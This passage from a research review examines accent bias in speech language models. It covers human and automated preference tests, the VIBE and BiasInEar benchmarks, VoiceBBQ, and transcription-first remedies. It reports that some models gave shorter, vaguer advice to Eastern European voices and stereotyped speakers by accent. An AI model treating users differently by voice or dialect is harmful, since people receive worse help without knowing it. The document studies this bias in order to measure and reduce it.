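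The preference figures come from a Plackett-Luce model, a standard way to turn many partial rankings into one scale. Each accent has a worth π, and the six add up to 1. The probability that people prefer a reply to accent *a* over a reply to accent *b* is

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{\pi_a}{\pi_a + \pi_b}$$

For Eastern European and US voices, this is 0.114 / (0.114 + 0.202), or about 36%. If the replies were equally good, it would be 50%. The differences from US English were statistically significant for Eastern European and Chinese voices. The participants saw only text, so their own reactions to accents cannot have affected their choices.

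OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni made fewer recognition errors on Eastern European voices than on any others, yet people liked the replies to these voices least. This is the experiment's best evidence that a model can recognize a speaker's words and still treat the speaker worse.

The evidence that accented speakers get lower scores even when their words are understood is weaker for LFM2-Audio. When asked to transcribe a question, this model sometimes answered it instead, so its error rates are a poor guide to what it understood. It also had the largest difference in helpfulness. On a scale of 1 to 5, an automatic judge rated its replies to Southern British voices 0.59 points higher than its replies to Eastern European ones. Its transcription error rate was 15.1% for Southern British, its lowest for any accent, and 57.4% for Eastern European, so the less helpful replies could partly result from recognition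 errors. Qwen3-Omni, which had low error rates, had a difference of only 0.14 points. The human test mixed replies from all three models, and repeating it without LFM2-Audio would show how much of the disparity remains when recognition is good.

The automatic judge, a version of Gemini, gave a less consistent picture than the human participants. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues used it in three ways:

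- **Separate ratings.** The judge rated each reply for helpfulness, assumed competence, formality and condescension. Across all three models, accent had no significant effect on any of these, and it accounted for about 0.2% of the variation in helpfulness.
- **Pairs.** The judge compared replies to two accents, twice for each pair with the order swapped. Replies to Eastern European voices won 142 comparisons, lost 192 and tied the rest, which the researchers report as significant (p = 0.007).
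- **Best and worst of six.** The judge chose Eastern European replies as the worst in 52 of 238 sets. About 40 would be expected by chance, and no accent differed significantly from US English.

The pairwise result is weaker than it looks. The significance test treats all 450 comparisons involving Eastern European voices as independent, but they used only 90 replies to those voices, each compared with five others, so one poor reply could lose five times. The researchers also singled out the Eastern European group after comparing six accents.

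The disadvantage was largest for the Eastern European woman's voice. Replies to it averaged 3.15 for helpfulness, compared with 3.62 for the Southern British woman's. The judge gave one of the two lowest ratings to about 100 of the 240 replies to the Eastern European voice, compared with 60 for the Southern British one. This matches the stronger bias against women that Maindidze and colleagues found among human interviewers, although here each group is represented by a single voice.

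Poor replies were usually vague and short. Replies with one of the two lowest ratings had a median length of 269 characters, compared with 517 for those with one of the two highest. The tone hardly changed, and 88% of respectfulness comparisons ended in a tie. A user who gets polite but thin advice cannot tell that someone with a different voice would have received better advice.

The results do not divide simply between native and foreign accents. In the human test, replies to Indian voices ranked first, while replies to Southern British voices ranked fourth, behind those to Latin American voices. With only two voices per accent, it is safer to conclude that a speaker's voice can affect how helpful the reply is than that these models are biased against Eastern Europeans in general.

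### Hobbies, shopping and job interviews

More speakers and real recordings would help separate accents from individual voices. *VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, April 2026) tested 12 speech LLMs on recordings of 406 second-language English speakers from the Speech Accent Archive. The speakers had six first languages between them and all read the same paragraph. The paper repeated the test with 24 speakers from L2-ARCTIC, who all read the same 400 sentences.

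Each model had five tasks: suggest hobbies for the speaker, guess what the speaker would buy in a luxury shop, write a short story about an imaginary person, assess the speaker as an actor, and review the speaker as a job candidate. Another language model extracted details, such as the hobby or the recommended pay, from the free-text answers. A person who checked 2,280 of these details agreed with 97.2% of them.

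The researchers then measured how much the answers varied by accent. For each accent group *g*, they calculated how often each answer *v* occurred, and compared this with the average over all groups:

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \frac{1}{2} \sum_{v} \left| P_g(v) - \bar{P}(v) \right|$$

They rescaled the result to run from 0 to 100, where 0 means every group gets the same mix of answers. Suppose a model recommends cooking to 60% of one group and hiking to the other 40%, and does the reverse for a second group. Each hobby averages 50% across the two groups, so each group is 10 percentage points from the average. The TVD is 0.1, which rescales to 20 when there are two groups.

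The table shows the average score over the 12 models for each task, and the number of models with a statistically significant difference between accents.

| Task | Speech Accent Archive, average score | Significant models | L2-ARCTIC, average score | Significant models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hobbies | 12.3 | 6 of 12 | 8.3 | 7 of 12 |
| Profiling a shopper | 11.7 | 3 of 12 | 6.3 | 8 of 12 |
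| Writing a story | 9.9 | 6 of 12 | 6.0 | 7 of 12 |
| Casting an actor | 8.3 | 3 of 12 | 4.6 | 9 of 12 |
| Reviewing a job candidate | 2.3 | 1 of 12 | 2.0 | 7 of 12 |

To test significance, the researchers shuffled the accent labels among the speakers 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled labels produced a difference as large as the real one. They shuffled whole speakers because 400 sentences from one person are not independent evidence. This makes their results more convincing than the comparison of pairs in *The Voice Behind the Words*.

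The average scores include a good deal of chance variation, because small groups rarely give exactly the same mix of answers even if the model ignores accent. For hobbies on the Speech Accent Archive, one of Google's Gemma models scored 16.4 without reaching significance, while Step-2-mini's score of 5.6 was significant. The number of models with significant scores is therefore a better guide than the average score. By that measure, accent clearly affected some models on every task. Models with more accent bias in one collection also tended to have more in the other.

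Job reviews had the lowest scores, but Lin, Hirota and colleagues warn against taking this as reassurance, even though these are the decisions with the most at stake. Most models gave nearly every candidate medium competence and average pay, which left little room for differences between groups. On the Speech Accent Archive, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and three other models scored exactly 0. The speakers in the recordings also read a set paragraph instead of answering an interview question, so the models had little to assess. Real interview answers could lead to more varied ratings, and accent might then have more influence.

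A high score does not necessarily mean that any group was worse off. A model that recommends cooking to French speakers and hiking to Korean speakers is relying on a stereotype, but it gives neither group a lower rating. *VIBE* shows that models respond differently to different second-language accents, but it cannot show whether they favour the standard accent, because its accent tests included no native speakers.

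### When the order of the answers matters more than the accent

Accent had much less effect on answers to spoken multiple-choice questions. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (Wei, Liao and colleagues, February 2026) introduced BiasInEar, a test of general knowledge in English, Chinese and Korean. A synthesiser read 400 questions in seven accents, with a male and a female voice for each accent and the four answer options in both original and reverse order. This gave 28 versions of each question and 11,200 recordings in total.

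They tested nine models. The next table uses their detailed results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged over the two voices.

| Language | Accents | Average accuracy | Largest difference between accents | Difference between answer orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | American, British, Indian | 79.6% | 0.7 points | 2.3 points |
| Chinese | Beijing, Northeastern | 62.9% | 1.7 points | 3.6 points |
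| Korean | Seoul, Jeolla | 61.9% | 1.6 points | 2.1 points |

In English, changing the accent altered the result on about three questions in 400, while reversing the order of the answers altered it on about nine. Reversing the order always lowered accuracy, by 0.5 to 6.75 points depending on the voice. Language had the largest effect. Wei and colleagues conclude that the models are relatively robust to accent and gender but highly sensitive to language and answer order.

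These results are compatible with the other studies because the tasks differ. A knowledge question has one correct answer that doesn't depend on who is speaking, so once the model understands the words, the voice adds little useful information. Accent can more easily influence a candidate's rating or a hobby suggestion, because there is no single correct answer and the request is about the speaker.

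The voices differ too, because Wei and colleagues created the accents by describing them to Google's speech synthesiser, without copying real speakers. They checked the recordings with two recognisers, at least one of which transcribed 91% of the English ones perfectly. Such clear speech is a poor test of how a model handles a strong accent. A model that answers these questions equally well in an "Indian" voice may still fail to understand a real speaker from Tamil Nadu, or give that speaker a lower rating.

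Accent can still affect a model's answers to multiple-choice questions when they concern social groups. *VoiceBBQ* (2025) is a spoken version of a test for stereotypes. Some of its questions give enough information to choose an answer, and for the rest the correct answer is "can't tell". For most topics, LLaMA-Omni had similar accuracy with American and British voices. But on questions that combined race with social class, it answered 39% correctly with American voices and 63% with British ones when the information was sufficient. When the information was insufficient, it answered 99.7% correctly with American voices and 84% with British ones. The model seems to have answered "can't tell" far more often when the voice was American. Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on the same questions differed between the two accents by about one percentage point or less.

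This result comes from one topic in one model, and the difference does not clearly favour either accent. But it shows that an average over many questions can hide a large effect on a few of them.

### Would a lower word error rate help?

Better recognition can remove only the part of the difference caused by recognition errors. If LFM2-Audio gave Eastern European voices vague advice because it misrecognized their questions, retrieved examples or an accent adapter might improve its replies. OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni already transcribed these voices more accurately than any others, so they had no recognition gap to close.

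The two problems may still share a cause. A model trained on few speakers with a given accent may both recognise their speech less accurately and respond to it differently, and more varied training data could help with both. But training only for accurate transcripts does not teach the model to ignore the accent when it writes a rating. Training a model to identify accents, as some of the systems that combine adapters do, could even make the accent easier to use in a judgement. Testing this would require measuring ratings before and after adaptation, which neither *VIBE* nor *The Voice Behind the Words* does.

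Steering might be more useful for ratings than it was for recognition. Bourrel and colleagues used steering to hide men's gender from a classifier, but this did not improve recognition. For ratings, a developer would want to hide a characteristic of the speaker without changing the transcript. The experiment could not show whether a model that rates speakers would become fairer, because the recognisers it used only transcribe. The classifier might also have missed other traces of the speaker that a language model could use.

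A more direct remedy would be to train a model on the same words in many voices and penalise it when its ratings differ. Cloned voices could supply the recordings cheaply, but the model might then learn to ignore differences between clones while still responding to differences between real people.

### Judging only the transcript

The simplest way to stop a model from rating applicants on their voices is to withhold the audio. A speech recogniser transcribes what they say, and a separate language model rates the transcript. If the language model is deterministic, two applicants with identical transcripts will get the same score.

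*The Model Hears You*, by He, Qi and colleagues, argues more broadly for limiting what audio models can access. It applies the principle of least privilege, a computer security rule that gives each part of a system only the access it needs for its task. A model that checks whether an applicant has answered a question correctly does not need information about how the applicant sounds.

Transcribing first brings back the problem of recognition errors, because the second model has no recording to check the transcript against. All nine recognisers that Ginjala and colleagues tested had higher error rates for Black speakers than for white speakers, so Black speakers' transcripts would contain more mistakes. If a recogniser transcribes "patients" as "patience", the speaker could lose marks even though the second model receives no audio.

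*NaijaS2ST* (2026) compared speech translation for the same English sentences spoken with Nigerian and Southern British accents. Accent substantially affected the best systems that transcribe before translating, and British speech generally gave better results. Naijá-Omni, an adapted version of the Omnilingual recogniser, generally improved translation for both accents, but British voices still did better in a comparison using synthetic speech. Methods that lower the word error rate directly help such systems, because the translation model receives only the transcript, but whether they make the systems fairer depends on which group's errors fall most.

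Text can also reveal a speaker's background. According to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), researchers at Dalhousie University found that LLMs can associate different English dialects with different stereotypes. A transcript removes a Pittsburgh speaker's pronunciation but keeps dialect grammar such as "My shirt needs ironed". Rewriting the answer in standard English would hide the dialect, but it could change the meaning, and the language model would receive words the applicant never said.

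Style can affect scores even when dialect plays no part. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) tested how LLMs score written interview answers, using 100 pairs of questions and responses. The models systematically gave lower scores to answers with hedging phrases such as "I think", although the content was equally good. If one group of applicants hedges more than another, that group would still be at a disadvantage when a model scores only the transcript. Many speech recognisers also leave out "um" and other fillers, and a transcript that keeps them could make a hesitant speaker look less capable.

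Some tasks require the audio. He and colleagues point out that transcription loses intonation and may hide the presence of a second speaker. "That went well" has the same transcript whether it is praise or sarcasm. A language test cannot assess pronunciation from text alone, and a voice assistant may need to detect a caller's distress from their voice. A developer could still use the audio only for the part of the task that requires it. A language test, for example, could score pronunciation from the recording and content from a checked transcript.

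Neither Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues nor Lin, Hirota and colleagues test transcription as a remedy. The experiment in *Foreign Accents and Employer Beliefs* (2025) suggests a way to test it. People acting as employers heard audio clips that either revealed or masked a worker's accent. A similar test of a speech LLM could use recordings of many real speakers of each accent reading the same script. The model would rate each answer from the audio, from an automatic transcript and from the correct text.

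Suppose that standard-accent speakers average 3.8 from the audio and speakers with another accent average 3.2. If the averages from automatic transcripts are 3.8 and 3.6, transcribing first has reduced the difference from 0.6 to 0.2 points. The remaining 0.2 points must come from recognition errors, because the correct text is the same for everyone and would give no difference. The system would therefore need a better recogniser for that accent. If the difference were still 0.6 points with automatic transcripts, transcribing first would have discarded everything the voice conveys without making the scores fairer.
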